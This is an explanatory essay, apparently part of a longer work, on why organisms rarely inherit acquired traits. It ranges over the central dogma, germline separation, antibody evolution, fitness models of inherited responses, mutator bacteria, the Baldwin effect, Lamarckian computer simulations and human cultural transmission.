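Rice comes closest to meeting all three tests, because the mark passed through both parents, lasted five generations without cold and improved seed set in the cold. Rice is also the example in which people chose which plants would breed.

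## Why bodies seldom write to their genes

Worms, rice and microbes can pass on some acquired changes, but no known organism translates an improvement in its body into the genetic changes that would produce it. The simplest explanation for the rarity of Lamarckian inheritance is that evolution can't reach a mechanism for this. Many animals also separate their germline from the rest of the body early in life, and biologists disagree about why.

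### No route from protein back to DNA

To make a protein, a cell copies a gene into messenger RNA and reads the copy three letters at a time. Each triplet specifies an amino acid, and the finished chain folds into a protein. In 1958 Francis Crick proposed that sequence information can't get out of a protein once it has gone in. He called this the central dogma. Reverse transcriptase doesn't break the rule, because it copies sequence from RNA, not from protein.

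The genetic code could be run backwards, from protein to gene. It has 61 triplets for 20 amino acids, so most amino acids have several possible triplets, but any of these would give a gene for the same protein. The difficulty is the machinery. According to Takeuchi and Kaneko's *Generalizing the central dogma as a cross-hierarchical principle of biology* (2025), Crick thought that reverse translation would require complicated equipment quite unlike what cells use for translation, and he saw no reason for a cell to need it. They also describe Koonin's argument that folding is the obstacle, because a machine would have to unfold a protein to read its amino acids in order, and unfolded proteins tend to form toxic clumps.

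It isn't settled how firm the rule is. *Does the central dogma still stand?* attributes the rule to the design of the translation system, since every reaction in translation is reversible in principle. Koonin (2015), in *Why the Central Dogma*, calls it a physical principle, because DNA holds information digitally, as a string of letters, and much of that information is irreversibly suppressed when it becomes the shape of a protein.

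An apparent exception turned up in 2026. Some bacteria defend themselves against viruses with a system called DRT3, in which one protein builds a strand of DNA that alternates between A and C without copying any DNA or RNA. The protein's shape determines which letter comes next. The biologist Samuel Sternberg said that this quite literally translates protein information into DNA (ScienceAlert, *Scientists Discover a Bizarre New Way Life Can Make DNA... Without DNA*). Niazi (2026), in *Protein-directed nucleotide selection in the DRT3 defense system*, disagrees, because the system doesn't read the protein's amino acids one by one. Either way, the protein always makes the same repeat, so it can't record anything that has happened to the cell.

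Reverse translation wouldn't help the blacksmith's children much anyway. Exercise thickens a muscle mainly by adding more of the proteins it already had, so translating those proteins back would reproduce the blacksmith's existing genes.

### Recipes and missing indexes

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins compares genes to a recipe. If a builder adds a window to a house, someone can measure it and draw it on the blueprint, because each part of the blueprint matches a part of the house. The words of a recipe don't match the crumbs of the cake in this way. A cake may be dry because it had too much flour or because it baked too long, so a baker can't tell from the cake which line of the recipe to change. Genes likewise affect how cells grow, divide and respond to each other, and the body results from all these steps.

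In *Out of Control* (1994), Kevin Kelly argues that the body has no index of which genes affect which traits. Many genes can affect one trait, and one gene can affect many. Kelly argues that tracing a change in the body back through embryonic development would take a tracking system almost as complex as the body. He compares the problem to finding the prime factors of a large number, which is much harder than multiplying them.

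The comparison with prime factors is loose. A number has only one set of prime factors, but many different genetic changes could thicken a muscle, and the body would need to find only one. Checking a proposed genetic change is harder, though, because it means growing another body, while checking a proposed factor takes a single division.

For the blacksmith's children to inherit stronger arms, the blacksmith's body would have to complete four steps:

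1. **Sense the change.** Muscle cells already detect strain and respond by making more protein. The body would also have to distinguish useful growth from, say, swelling after an injury.
2. **Trace it to genes.** Suppose that 1,000 places in the genome affect muscle size, and that changing any one of them makes muscles 0.1% larger or smaller. A 10% increase would take about 100 changes, all in the right direction. If the body changed 100 of these places at random, most gains and losses would cancel out. The typical result would be a change of about √100 × 0.1%, or 1%, and a loss would be as likely as a gain.
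3. **Encode it in DNA.** Enzymes would have to make each chosen edit and leave the rest of the genome alone.
4. **Deliver it to the germline.** The edits would have to reach the cells that give rise to eggs or sperm. Women are born with all their egg cells, as Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, point out, so a woman who took up blacksmithing at 25 would have to edit cells that formed before her birth.

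The second step is probably the hardest, because no known organism can calculate how each gene contributed to a trait, as training does for the weights of a neural network. Delivery has at least a partial precedent in worms, where RNA that a worm has eaten can silence genes in its germline.

Sometimes a change to one gene would be enough. Cattle without a working copy of the myostatin gene, for example, grow unusually large muscles. But their calves are often so big that the cows need surgery to give birth. A body that had found the right gene would still have no way to predict the difficult births.

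CRISPR avoids nearly all of these steps. The viral DNA it stores needs no tracing or encoding, and a single-celled microbe has no separate germline to deliver it to.

A response that evolved in advance can also avoid the tracing problem. Suppose a species often goes through famines that last several generations. Ordinary selection could produce a set of genes that helps young animals survive famine, and a chemical mark from a hungry parent could switch it on. The mark would need to carry only one bit. This works only for conditions that a lineage has met many times, so it couldn't pass on a new skill. The tracing problem explains why general write-back is missing, but not why simple inherited switches aren't more common. In mammals, part of the reason is that epigenetic marks are erased in each generation.

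### Open and closed germlines

Takeuchi and Kaneko distinguish two meanings of "the separation of germline and body." Nearly all animals have body cells that never give rise to eggs or sperm. Far fewer set their germline aside early in development, as vertebrates and insects do. A sponge keeps stem cells throughout its life that can produce both body cells and eggs or sperm. The worm *C. elegans* sets its germline aside after only four cell divisions, and if researchers remove those cells, the worm develops normally but has no eggs or sperm.

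When reproductive cells separate early from body cells, mutations in the body cells don't reach the offspring. *Do plants have a segregated germline?* describes a continuum, in which the later the separation, the longer such mutations can be passed on. Plants generally form their reproductive cells late, from tissues that also produce stems and leaves, so a mutation in a growing branch can end up in its seeds.

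Evidence from plants suggests that the tracing problem hinders Lamarckian inheritance more than the barrier between body and germline does. Plants and sponges don't set their germline apart early, so they should show a lot of Lamarckian inheritance if early separation were the main obstacle. Plants do pass on some epigenetic marks, as the rice experiments show, but biologists know of no plant that turns a useful acquired trait into the matching DNA changes. Mutations in the plant's body can reach its offspring, but they are as random as any others.

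### Selfish cells

In *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987), Leo Buss proposed that early separation of the germline evolved to restrain selfish cells. Only cells that give rise to eggs or sperm leave descendants after the body dies. A mutation that makes a cell's descendants more likely to become eggs or sperm, and less likely to do the body's other work, will therefore be overrepresented in the next generation, even if it harms the body. If the embryo sets its germline aside after four divisions, such a mutation has only those four divisions in which to arise and enter the germline. Buss's theory is that plants can have open germlines because their rigid cell walls stop mutant cells from spreading through the plant.

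Seger (1988), reviewing Buss's *The Evolution of Individuality*, found the idea interesting but doubted that enough mutations arise within one developing body to drive the process. Buss had drawn on slime molds, whose separate cells crawl together to form a stalk and spores. Cheating cells can exploit unrelated cells in such a group, whereas most plant and animal embryos grow from a single cell.

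Starting from a single cell also limits cheating. If a selfish mutant becomes an egg, every cell in the offspring carries the mutation, leaving no cooperative cells to exploit. Radzvilavicius, Hadjivasiliou and colleagues (2016), in *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline*, argue that selfish cells could therefore have caused the germline to separate early under few conditions, if any.

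Few cases of such cheating are known. Cancer cells multiply at the body's expense, but they almost always die with it. In their 2022 review, Howe and colleagues give only one animal example of cells that stop helping to build the body and produce eggs and sperm instead. The example is *Botryllus*, a sea squirt whose colonies can fuse and mix cells with different genes. In men, some mutations make sperm-producing stem cells multiply faster and cause developmental disorders in the men's children. But these cells compete inside the germline, so separating the germline early doesn't prevent it.

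The rarity of cheating is ambiguous, because it could mean that the defenses work. But many animals with open germlines also seem to do well, including flatworms that reproduce only by splitting in two, which laboratories have kept for decades.

### Mutations, mitochondria and specialized cells

A second explanation is that early separation protects the germline from damage. Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos, in *Soma as transmission control in multicellular evolution*, describe the "dirty work" hypothesis, in which body cells take on the activities that cause mutations so that reproductive cells can avoid them. This fits eggs better than sperm. According to Radzvilavicius and colleagues, the cells that produce a man's sperm have divided about 30 times by puberty and 400 times by the age of 30, and each division can introduce copying errors. Plants limit errors in another way, by reducing the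 number of cell divisions in the tissues that form flowers, according to *Can Unicellular Organisms Sequester a Germline?*.

Radzvilavicius and colleagues propose a third explanation, based on mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food. Mitochondria have their own DNA, and a dividing cell distributes them at random, so some daughter cells get more faulty ones than others. More divisions before eggs form mean more copying errors, but also more variation between eggs, which helps selection remove the worst mitochondria.

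In their model, a cell with *M* mitochondria, of which *m* are faulty, has fitness

*ω* = 1 − (*m*/*M*)²

In the model, a cell with 20% faulty mitochondria has a fitness of 0.96, and one with 60% has 0.64. An open germline does better when copying errors are rare, because the variation is worth having, but setting eggs aside early is better when errors are common. The team suggests that plants and simple animals have low error rates, while the active animals that appeared about 540 million years ago had higher ones. The model accounts for both open and closed germlines, but the team chose its mutation rates to show how the model behaves and didn't measure them in particular species.

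A fourth possibility is that cells can specialize further if they don't have to remain able to produce eggs or sperm.

*Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* (Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin, 2024) compared 129 lineages of plants, animals, fungi and algae. Lineages that set their germline aside early had more types of cell for their size, as Buss's theory would predict. But the pattern held only among animals. Some green algae related to *Volvox* also separate their germline early and haven't become as complex. Starting life from a single cell in every generation, which should also suppress selfish cells, had no clear link to the number of cell types. The team couldn't tell whether early separation helped by reducing conflict or by freeing cells to specialize.

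### Whether selection favored the barrier

Early separation of the germline from the body is unlikely to be a pure accident. The first animals probably had open germlines, and *Primordial germ cells* reports that early commitment to the germline evolved independently many times among vertebrates. *Paramecium* and its relatives have a similar division within a single cell, with one nucleus that runs the cell and another that stays mostly silent. When they reproduce sexually, they destroy the working nucleus and build a new one from the silent nucleus, so changes in the old working nucleus are lost.

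The implications for Lamarckian inheritance depend on why selection favored separating the germline from the rest of the body. If Buss is right, lineages that let body cells contribute to the germline suffered from selfish cells and were outcompeted by lineages that didn't, which would support the view that letting the body write to its genes is evolutionarily unstable. If the benefit was fewer mutations, the separation shows that unfiltered changes from the body do more harm than good. If the benefit was better mitochondria or more specialized cells, shutting out the body's changes was a by-product and isn't evidence about whether they were harmful.

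The evidence doesn't settle which reason is right. Even Buss's explanation gives the instability view only limited support, because it concerns selfish mutations, which a mechanism that wrote only useful changes would keep out. Plants and sponges have also kept open germlines for hundreds of millions of years, so an open germline is not fatal.

Takeuchi and Kaneko extend the idea of conflict to DNA and protein. They assume that early molecules both stored information and did chemical work inside primitive cells. A molecule can't serve as a template for copying while it is folded to do this work, so work that helps the cell reduces how often the molecule is copied. Selection within a cell therefore favors molecules that do less work, while selection between cells favors molecules that do more.

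In the model, each molecule can take two forms, and copying either form can produce both. The amount of work that one form does changes by approximately

*B* − *W* × *s*

per unit of time. Here *B* is how much the amount of work varies between cells, *W* is how much it varies among molecules within a cell, and *s* is that form's share of all copying. Suppose *B* is 1 and *W* is 3. If both forms have half the copying, both become lazier, at a rate of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. But if one form has only 30% of the copying, it works harder over time (1 − 0.9 = +0.1), while the other quickly becomes lazier (1 − 2.1 = −1.1). Working harder reduces the first form's share of copying still further. Eventually one form does all the work and leaves no copies, like a protein, and the other does no work and passes on all the information, like a gene.

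If this is how the one-way flow began, selection is part of the reason there is no route from protein to DNA. But the model explains only why working molecules stopped being copied. Its molecules never acquire useful changes during their lifetimes, so it can't show whether passing on such changes would have been harmful.

### Antibodies

Antibodies are a better test, because a vertebrate improves its antibody genes during its own life. Antibodies are proteins that stick to invaders such as viruses and bacteria. White blood cells called B cells make them. Each B cell builds its antibody genes by cutting and joining segments of DNA in its own combination, so the body has millions of different antibodies before it meets a particular disease.

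During an infection, B cells multiply if their antibodies happen to stick to the invader. Many then mutate their antibody genes at about one letter in a thousand per division, roughly a million times the normal rate. The stretches of DNA that determine what an antibody sticks to have about 700 letters in total, so a cell gains about 0.7 mutations in them per division. Most of these mutations are useless or harmful. But the B cells compete for pieces of the invader and for signals from other immune cells, and those with the stickiest antibodies are the most likely to survive and divide again. After a few weeks, the antibodies may bind a hundred times more tightly than at the start.

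This is Darwinian evolution inside one body, and its results are lost when the body dies. A mother can pass antibodies to her young through the placenta or in milk, which protects them for a while, but the young don't inherit her improved genes.

Here the improvement is already a DNA sequence in a known gene, so the blacksmith's tracing problem doesn't arise and only delivery to the germline remains. In 1979 the immunologist Edward Steele proposed that viruses carry improved genes from body cells to the germline, but other researchers failed to reproduce his main evidence, which came from experiments on mice. The route isn't far-fetched, because viruses have inserted their own DNA into the germline many times, and their remains make up about 8% of the human genome. Vertebrates with antibodies have also had more than 400 million years to evolve it.

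Antibodies therefore favor the explanation that write-back would do more harm than good over the explanation that evolution can't reach it. One likely harm is a narrower range of antibodies. When researchers give mice a ready-assembled antibody gene in every cell, most of their B cells make that one antibody, which leaves fewer to recognize new diseases. A safer mechanism would copy only the improved segment back into its original place in the germline, but that would take more precise machinery, which would be harder to evolve. So the difficulty of evolving write-back may still be part of the answer. Antibodies give no direct support to the view that write-back is evolutionarily unstable, because no vertebrate lineage is known to have had this ability and lost it.

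## Whether inheriting acquired changes would pay

Perhaps vertebrates never evolved a way to pass on improved antibody genes because it wouldn't have helped them. The same could be true of other acquired changes. Suppose a body could write anything it acquired into its genes. Selection would favor this ability only if its carriers left more descendants in the long run. That would depend on which changes they passed on and how long those changes stayed useful.

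### Injuries and improvements

Like Flegr, Dawkins warns in *The Blind Watchmaker* that bodies mostly acquire damage, which would accumulate over generations if it were inherited. He also asks why any acquired changes are improvements. Friction wears away the sole of a shoe, but the sole of a foot thickens, only because animals whose skin happened to respond that way left more descendants. Learning depends on past selection too. Animals benefit from learning to avoid what hurts only because selection has made dangerous things tend to hurt. Dawkins imagines breeding animals that enjoy injury, in padded cages with vets on hand. They would learn as readily as other animals, but in the wild they would die from doing what they had learned.

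So write-back needs a filter that favors improvements over injuries, and natural selection has to supply it. Suppose that one acquired change in 20 is an improvement, the other 19 are injuries, and an improvement helps descendants as much as an injury harms them. Write-back then helps the lineage only if the filter is more than 19 times as likely to pass on a given improvement as a given injury.

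That is demanding, but Dawkins grants that the problem is "not necessarily insuperable." Bodies already have part of such a filter, because skin thickens and scars through different processes. A mechanism that responded only to thickening would not pass on scars.

Dawkins's other objection is that use improves only some organs, and a filter wouldn't change that. Exercise enlarges a muscle, but light passing through the lens of an eye doesn't make the lens clearer. Lenses would still have to evolve through mutation and selection. This limits what inheriting acquired changes could achieve, though an ability with limited benefits can still spread.

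### A parent's conditions and its offspring's

Even a real improvement helps offspring only if they meet the conditions it suits. A simple model shows how much this matters.

Suppose the environment is in one of two states, wet or dry, and every animal is born suited to one of them. An animal born suited to the wrong state has only a fraction *w* as many offspring as one born suited to the right state. During its life, each animal judges which state the environment is in, and is right with probability *a*. It does this too late to change how many offspring it has, but they inherit the result and are born suited to the state it judged. The environment stays the same from one generation to the next with probability *s*.

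In a large population, a share *a* of the parents learn the right state. If the environment then stays the same, their offspring are well suited and the others are not, so the population multiplies by *a* + (1 − *a*)*w*. If the environment changes, the parents who were wrong have the well-suited offspring, and the population multiplies by (1 − *a*) + *aw*. Because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, the long-run winner is the type with the highest average logarithm of growth. For animals that copy what they learned into their offspring, this is

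*s* ln(*a* + (1 − *a*)*w*) + (1 − *s*) ln((1 − *a*) + *aw*)

A rival type ignores what parents learn. All its members are born suited to the commoner state, which occurs a fraction *p* of the time, and its long-run growth is

(1 − *p*) ln *w*

A value of zero would mean that every animal was always well suited. The results below assume that the more common state occurs 70% of the time (*p* = 0.7) and that a mismatch halves the number of offspring (*w* = 0.5).

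| Type | Accuracy of learning, *a* | Chance that conditions last, *s* | Long-run log growth | Numbers after 100 generations, compared with the fixed type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None needed | Any | −0.208 | Equal |
| Copying | 0.95 | 0.9 | −0.087 | About 175,000 times as many |
| Copying | 0.95 | 0.6 | −0.273 | About 1/665 as many |
| Copying | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.236 | About 1/17 as many |

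Copying wins by a wide margin when parents learn accurately and conditions last, but it loses when either is lacking. If parents learn the right state with 95% accuracy, copying beats the fixed type only when conditions carry over to the next generation more than about 70% of the time. If conditions carry over 90% of the time, parents' accuracy must exceed about 66% for copying to win.

When *s* = 0.6, a parent's experience is almost no guide to the conditions its offspring will meet. Two generations in a row match 60% of the time, but they would match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) even if the environment's state were drawn independently each generation, with a 70% chance of the more common one. The fixed type does better than copying because its genes reflect how common each state is over many generations.

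Some animals could also learn soon enough to benefit themselves. If they learned with the same accuracy of 0.95, and the process of learning itself didn't reduce their fitness, their long-run growth would be ln(0.975), or about −0.025, however often the environment changed. Copying can only match this, and only if the environment never changes. Inheriting what a parent learned is therefore most valuable when learning is slow or dangerous, or takes a lot of resources. For example, a young rat can't safely find out which foods are deadly by trying them.

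### Keeping up with changing conditions

Lachmann and Jablonka (1996) similarly argue in *The Inheritance of Phenotypes* that inheriting a response is beneficial when conditions last longer than a generation and organisms suffer while adjusting by themselves.

In their model, the environment switches between two states every *n* generations. If offspring switch between two forms at random, the best switching rate is about 1/*n*. Suppose organisms in the right form multiply by 1.1 each generation, those in the wrong form multiply by 0.9, and conditions change every 27 generations. A population then grows by 3% per generation if 5% of its offspring switch, but shrinks by 1% if only 0.1% do.

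Ordinary mutations at any one place in the DNA are even rarer. Lachmann and Jablonka therefore predict that genes for dealing with such conditions will often be inherited in unusual ways. Some disease-causing microbes fit this prediction. *E. coli* that infect the urinary tract switch production of certain hairlike structures on and off, and the setting depends on methylation at two sites near the gene.

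Lachmann and Jablonka also let the environment trigger the switch, so that only organisms in the wrong form change. When conditions last 20 generations, the best random rate does only as well as a trigger that works on 5.5% of the organisms that need it. A higher random rate would do more harm than good because it would also switch organisms already in the right form. A trigger doesn't have this drawback, so the more reliably it works, the better. The main benefit of directed change in this model is that a lineage can change quickly without losing what already works.

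The ideal inherited response lasts for a while and then fades or reverses. Inherited silencing in worms lasts about the right length of time for conditions that persist for a few generations, though no experiment has shown that it evolved for this purpose. *The adaptive advantage of phenotypic memory in changing environments* (Oborny, Molnár and colleagues, 1995) found that organisms with such temporary inheritance can do better than even those that adjust well during their own lives, if the environment changes at random. The wet-and-dry model can't produce this result, because its timely learners adjust instantly and without losing fitness.

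Rivoire and Leibler (2013), in *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution*, model a continuous trait whose best value drifts over the generations, as the best length for a giraffe's neck might drift with the height of the trees. In terms of this example, they compare a giraffe that uses imperfect information about current conditions to adjust its own neck with one that uses the same information to adjust the neck length its young inherit. Adjusting what the young inherit does better when successive generations face similar conditions, and adjusting the giraffe's own neck does better when they don't. This held for all eight combinations of noise levels they tried.

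They also work out how much a lineage should trust new experience. In a limiting case, where only organisms with exactly the right trait survive, the best value to pass on is

(*C* × *r* × inherited value + *E* × new reading) / (*C* + *E*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the conditions of successive generations, *E* is the variance of the random change in conditions between generations, and *C* is the variance of the error in the reading. If *C* is three times *E*, the new reading gets a weight of 1/4. Engineers use the same rule, called a Kalman filter, to combine an aircraft's predicted position with the latest signal from its sensors. Even if write-back carries no penalty, a lineage should therefore make only small changes to its heritable record when its information is poor.

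Another version of the model addresses the barrier between body and germline. Here, bodies differ from what their genes specify only by chance, and a parent can pass on some of those differences. This helps because bodies that survive to breed tend to be well suited to their conditions. Rivoire and Leibler find that selection eliminates inheritance from the body in only two extreme cases. If conditions are completely unpredictable, inheriting anything from a parent is useless, whether it comes from the parent's genes or its body. If conditions never change, a germline sealed off from the body is best, and they suggest that this applies to the "housekeeping" genes that every cell needs.

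That might explain why animals protect some genes from the body's influence, but a separate germline protects all of them. The model also leaves out the burden of the machinery that write-back needs and selection doesn't. Rivoire and Leibler say this omission prevents a fair comparison of their benefits.

### Why microbes inherit immunity and vertebrates don't

Immunity is a good test of the theory because organisms deal with disease in very different ways. *Diversity of immune strategies explained by adaptation to pathogen statistics* (Mayer, Mora and colleagues, 2015) models a disease that, in each generation, appears with probability *α* if absent and disappears with probability *β* if present. The disease is present a fraction *α*/(*α* + *β*) of the time, and its typical timescale is −1/ln(1 − *α* − *β*) generations. For example, if *α* is 0.02 and *β* is 0.06, the disease is present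 a quarter of the time, with a timescale of about 12 generations.

An unprotected organism has many fewer offspring if it is infected. Protection reduces this loss, but may itself lower the number of offspring, even when the disease is absent. The team found that the strategy with the fastest long-run growth depended on the disease.

| Disease | Best strategy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, lasts many generations | Acquire protection on meeting the disease and pass it on | CRISPR |
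| Rare, soon gone | Inherit a cheap ability to build a defense when needed | Antibodies |
| Common, soon gone | Inherit a strong defense that is always on | Proteins that recognize parts shared by many bacteria |
| Common, lasts many generations | Gain and lose protection at random | Bacteria that switch the proteins viruses attach to on or off |

"Soon gone" here is measured in generations, which are much shorter in microbes than in vertebrates. Bacteria that divide every hour go through 8,760 generations in a year, while one human generation takes 20 years or more. A strain of virus that circulates for a year therefore persists through thousands of generations of these bacteria, but it has usually gone before a person's children could be exposed to it. Small populations also favored the antibody strategy over the CRISPR one in the team's simulations, and vertebrates generally have much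 smaller populations than bacteria.

This is a good reason why vertebrates might not benefit from writing improved antibody genes into the germline even if they could, though it's incomplete, since malaria and tuberculosis have infected people for thousands of years. Mayer and colleagues knew which organisms had which immune system before they built the model, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. But they let the model vary how much protection burdens organisms, how organisms acquire it and how reliably they pass it on, and the four strategies emerged as the best combinations without being built in.

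### Genes that change how other genes change

A gene that made acquired changes heritable would be a modifier gene, which is a gene that changes how other genes mutate, recombine or pass to offspring. A modifier can spread without directly helping its carriers if it tends to occur in the same organisms as good versions of other genes.

In 1986 the mathematical biologists Uri Liberman and Marcus Feldman published a general result, known as the reduction principle, that selection favors modifiers that lower the mutation rate and removes those that raise it. They assumed a very large population in constant conditions that had already reached a balance between mutation and selection. They also assumed that the modifier has no other effect on its carriers and changes all the relevant mutation rates by the same proportion.

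This is because by then the common genes are mostly good, so most changes to them are harmful. Suppose the best type in an asexual population has a 0.2% chance of mutating into something worse each time it reproduces. A modifier that halves this chance lets 99.9% of offspring keep the good genes instead of 99.8%, an advantage of about 0.1% per generation. That is enough for the modifier to spread in a large population.

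The principle counts against write-back that makes careless changes in a settled population. It doesn't apply to write-back whose changes are mostly improvements, because it concerns modifiers that only raise or lower existing mutation rates, without making mutations any more likely to help. It also doesn't cover a population that is still adapting, where suppressing change can do harm. Glickman and Sycara, in *Evolvability and Static vs. Dynamic Fitness*, describe this as a common hazard in artificial evolution, where a population can evolve to suppress variation and the search then stalls too early.

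Mutation rates can rise sharply while a population is still adapting, as experiments with *E. coli* show. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations from a single strain and kept them growing in the same sugar solution. By 10,000 generations, three of them had mutation rates roughly 100 times normal because genes that correct copying errors had broken. A broken repair gene is usually harmful by itself. But bacteria copy their whole genome when they divide, so if a high-mutation cell, or mutator, gains a very useful mutation, the broken gene spreads along with it.

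A mutator has a reasonable chance of this only once it is fairly common. If mutators make up 1% of a population and mutate 100 times as fast as the other cells, they produce about half of all new mutations, including the good ones. If they make up 0.01%, they produce about 1%. In 1983 Lin Chao and Edward Cox reported that mutator *E. coli* outcompeted normal *E. coli* only when the mutators started above a certain frequency.

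The disadvantages of a high mutation rate appear later. After a mutator took over one of Lenski's populations, new mutations that cut the mutation rate by about half spread through it. Antoine Giraud and colleagues put mutator and normal *E. coli* into the guts of mice that had no bacteria of their own. The mutators did better at first because they adapted faster, but the advantage disappeared once the bacteria were well adapted. By then the mutators had also accumulated mutations that did no harm in the gut but made them worse at living elsewhere.

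Mutators are the closest experimental parallel to the idea that write-back is evolutionarily unstable. A gene for write-back could likewise spread because of a few early successes while errors built up elsewhere in the genome. The parallel is limited because mutators make changes at random. Also, none of Lenski's mutator populations died out, and the one that lowered its mutation rate kept the useful mutations it had gained.

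Sexual reproduction makes it harder for a modifier to spread this way. When two genes are on different chromosomes, reshuffling halves the association between them in every generation. A write-back gene in a sexual animal would soon be separated from the improvements it had made, and animals without the gene would inherit many of them. The gene would have to keep producing new improvements for selection to keep favoring it.

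### Learning can guide evolution without write-back

Organisms with a write-back gene would also have to compete with organisms that already get some of the same benefit without it. In 1896 James Mark Baldwin and Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that learning can guide evolution even if nothing an animal learns enters its genes. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) demonstrated this process, now called the Baldwin effect, with a deliberately extreme simulation.

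Each simulated organism had a neural network with 20 possible connections, and the network was useful only if all 20 were set correctly. Only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible settings was correct. An organism with 19 correct connections did no better than one with none, so natural selection could not favor partial progress.

Hinton and Nowlan then let genes leave some connections open, for the organism to set by trial and error during its life. An organism born with ten correct connections and ten open ones has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, settings to try. With 1,000 random guesses, it has about a 62% chance of finding the right one. An organism born with 11 correct connections has only 512 settings to try, so it usually succeeds sooner and has more offspring. Genes for correct connections therefore spread a few at a time, although no organism passes on the connections it learned.

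If learning has drawbacks, such as the time and energy it takes, and conditions are stable, selection can then replace learned skills with innate ones. Over many generations this can look just like Lamarckian inheritance, because descendants are born with a skill their ancestors had to learn. But it is much slower, because mutations that produce the skill have to arise and then spread through selection.

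### Simulations in which write-back is free

A programmer can let simulated organisms pass on acquired changes without any penalty, and compare them with organisms that can't. *Out of Control* describes how David Ackley and Michael Littman of Bellcore, a telephone research company, did this in the early 1990s. They divided about a million small programs among 16,000 processors. Each program had a "gene" and a "body," which started as a copy of the gene and then changed during the program's life. Only the programs whose bodies best solved a problem reproduced.

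Programs in the Darwinian run passed on the genes they were born with, while those in the Lamarckian run could pass on their improved bodies instead. On the complicated problems Ackley and Littman studied, the Lamarckian run found solutions almost twice as good. Programs in both runs could improve during their lives, so the difference came from passing on those improvements. "It seems really stupid that nature is Darwinian and not Lamarckian," Ackley said, speaking as a computer scientist. But the programs' bodies were written in the same code as their genes, so passing on an improvement didn't require tracing it back to the genes responsible, as it would for a blacksmith.

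Ackley and Littman's result fits the wet-and-dry model, because a problem that stays the same is equivalent to an environment that never changes. Lo and Zhao also find, in a mathematical model, that Lamarckian evolution is faster than Darwinian evolution if learning is effective enough. In Sasaki and Tokoro's simulations, Lamarckian inheritance did worse than Darwinian inheritance in changing environments but much better in a stable one. Later programs that adjusted how much learning offspring inherited could cope with both kinds of environment.

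Write-back can be a disadvantage even if the problem never changes. If the possible solutions form a landscape in which better solutions are higher up, learning is a climb to the top of the nearest hill. With write-back, an organism's offspring start at the top of that hill. If the hill is low but easy to find, the whole population may gather there, leaving too little variety to reach a higher one. On some problems in experiments from the 1990s, evolution with write-back got stuck on the same low hill as evolution without learning, while evolution in which organisms learned but didn't pass on what they learned reached the highest hill.

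In a model that the science writer Brian Hayes published in 1999, Lamarckian evolution was not noticeably more efficient than natural selection. Unauthorized Science's *Darwin, Lamarck, and McFadden*, an essay sympathetic to Lamarck, objects that Hayes made beneficial mutations unrealistically common. This could well matter, because an organism that always found an improvement by learning would be ten times as efficient as one that mutated at random if one mutation in ten were beneficial, and a million times as efficient if one in a million were.

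Results from recent simulations are similarly mixed. In De Bruin and colleagues' work, write-back helped robots in conflicting environments only if they had a sensor, but *Organismal Agency and Rapid Adaptation* (Le, 2026) reports a large advantage from inheriting acquired changes. Its organisms are patterns on a grid of 100 squares that must match a target shape, such as a T or a cross, which changes occasionally. The score is the number of squares that the pattern and the target share, divided by the number that either of them covers. One population evolves by mutation alone. In another, each organism also tries 20 variations during its life but passes on none of what it finds. In a third, organisms record their successful patterns in a library, which their offspring inherit. The population with libraries adapted 3.8 times as fast as the one with mutation alone.

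Write-back probably explains only part of the advantage. The organisms with libraries built their patterns from ready-made lines and corners, the parts that make up the targets, while the other organisms had to get individual squares right. Those organisms might have done much better with the same building blocks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inheriting what parents learned. The library is still a promising design for a changing environment, because a new pattern doesn't have to replace an old one. If the T comes back as the target, a lineage that has matched it before may still have the pattern. A CRISPR array has the same benefit.

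All these simulations measure how quickly a population adapts or how good its solutions become, not how long its lineages last. An earlier simulation by Ackley and Littman, described in *Out of Control*, gives a hint about that. Small creatures evolved in a world of food and walls until the best of them lived very long lives. Ackley noticed that even these creatures weren't using some resources, and edited their genes so that they would. The edited creatures scored higher individually than any before them, but their populations were always smaller than those of the unedited ones. They never died out, though Ackley doubted that they could last more than 300 generations. His edits were design with foresight, not Lamarckian inheritance, and he could see the creatures' whole world, but he still hadn't foreseen that better individuals would make a smaller population.

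## Human culture as inheritance of acquired traits

People pass on what they learn without changing their genes. A potter who finds that adding sand to clay stops pots from cracking can teach this to an apprentice, who can then work on improving the firing. Culture, meaning what people learn from each other, is the largest natural case of one generation inheriting what another acquired. It is also old enough to test the claim that lineages are unstable when they inherit acquired traits.

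Cultural inheritance has served humans well so far. In the last 60,000 years they have spread over a wider range than any other land species, and Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that social learning was essential to that spread. In *Culture*, Boyd cites Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition of 1845. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where the Central Inuit have raised children for at least 700 years. The sailors were presumably as clever as the Inuit, but nobody had taught them how to live there.

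### Guided variation

In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, Boyd and Richerson (1985) call what the potter does "guided variation". People learn a practice from others, change it based on their own experience, and pass on the changed version.

Suppose the practice is a number, such as the percentage of sand in the clay. Each learner copies a value and then experiments, which moves the value part of the way toward *H*, the value that experience favors. If learners keep a fraction *a* of what they copied, the population's mean changes by the rule

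*m*ₖ₊₁ = *a* × *m*ₖ + (1 − *a*) × *H*

The distance from *H* is therefore multiplied by *a* in each generation. If potters start at 10% sand, *H* is 30% and *a* is 0.9, the mean reaches 12% after one generation and about 23% after ten, without any single potter having to find *H*. But *H* is only the proportion that the potters' judgment favors, so if they judge badly, the mean moves just as steadily toward the wrong proportion.

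Unlike guided variation, selection among variants requires people to differ in their practices. Collins's *Doing cultural evolution right* explains this with the Price equation, which splits any change in a population's mean into two parts. One is the covariance between a trait and success, which is large when people with different practices differ greatly in success. The other is the change that happens during transmission. If every potter uses 10% sand, there are no variants to select among and the covariance is zero. Guided variation still moves the mean to 12%, because all the change happens during transmission.

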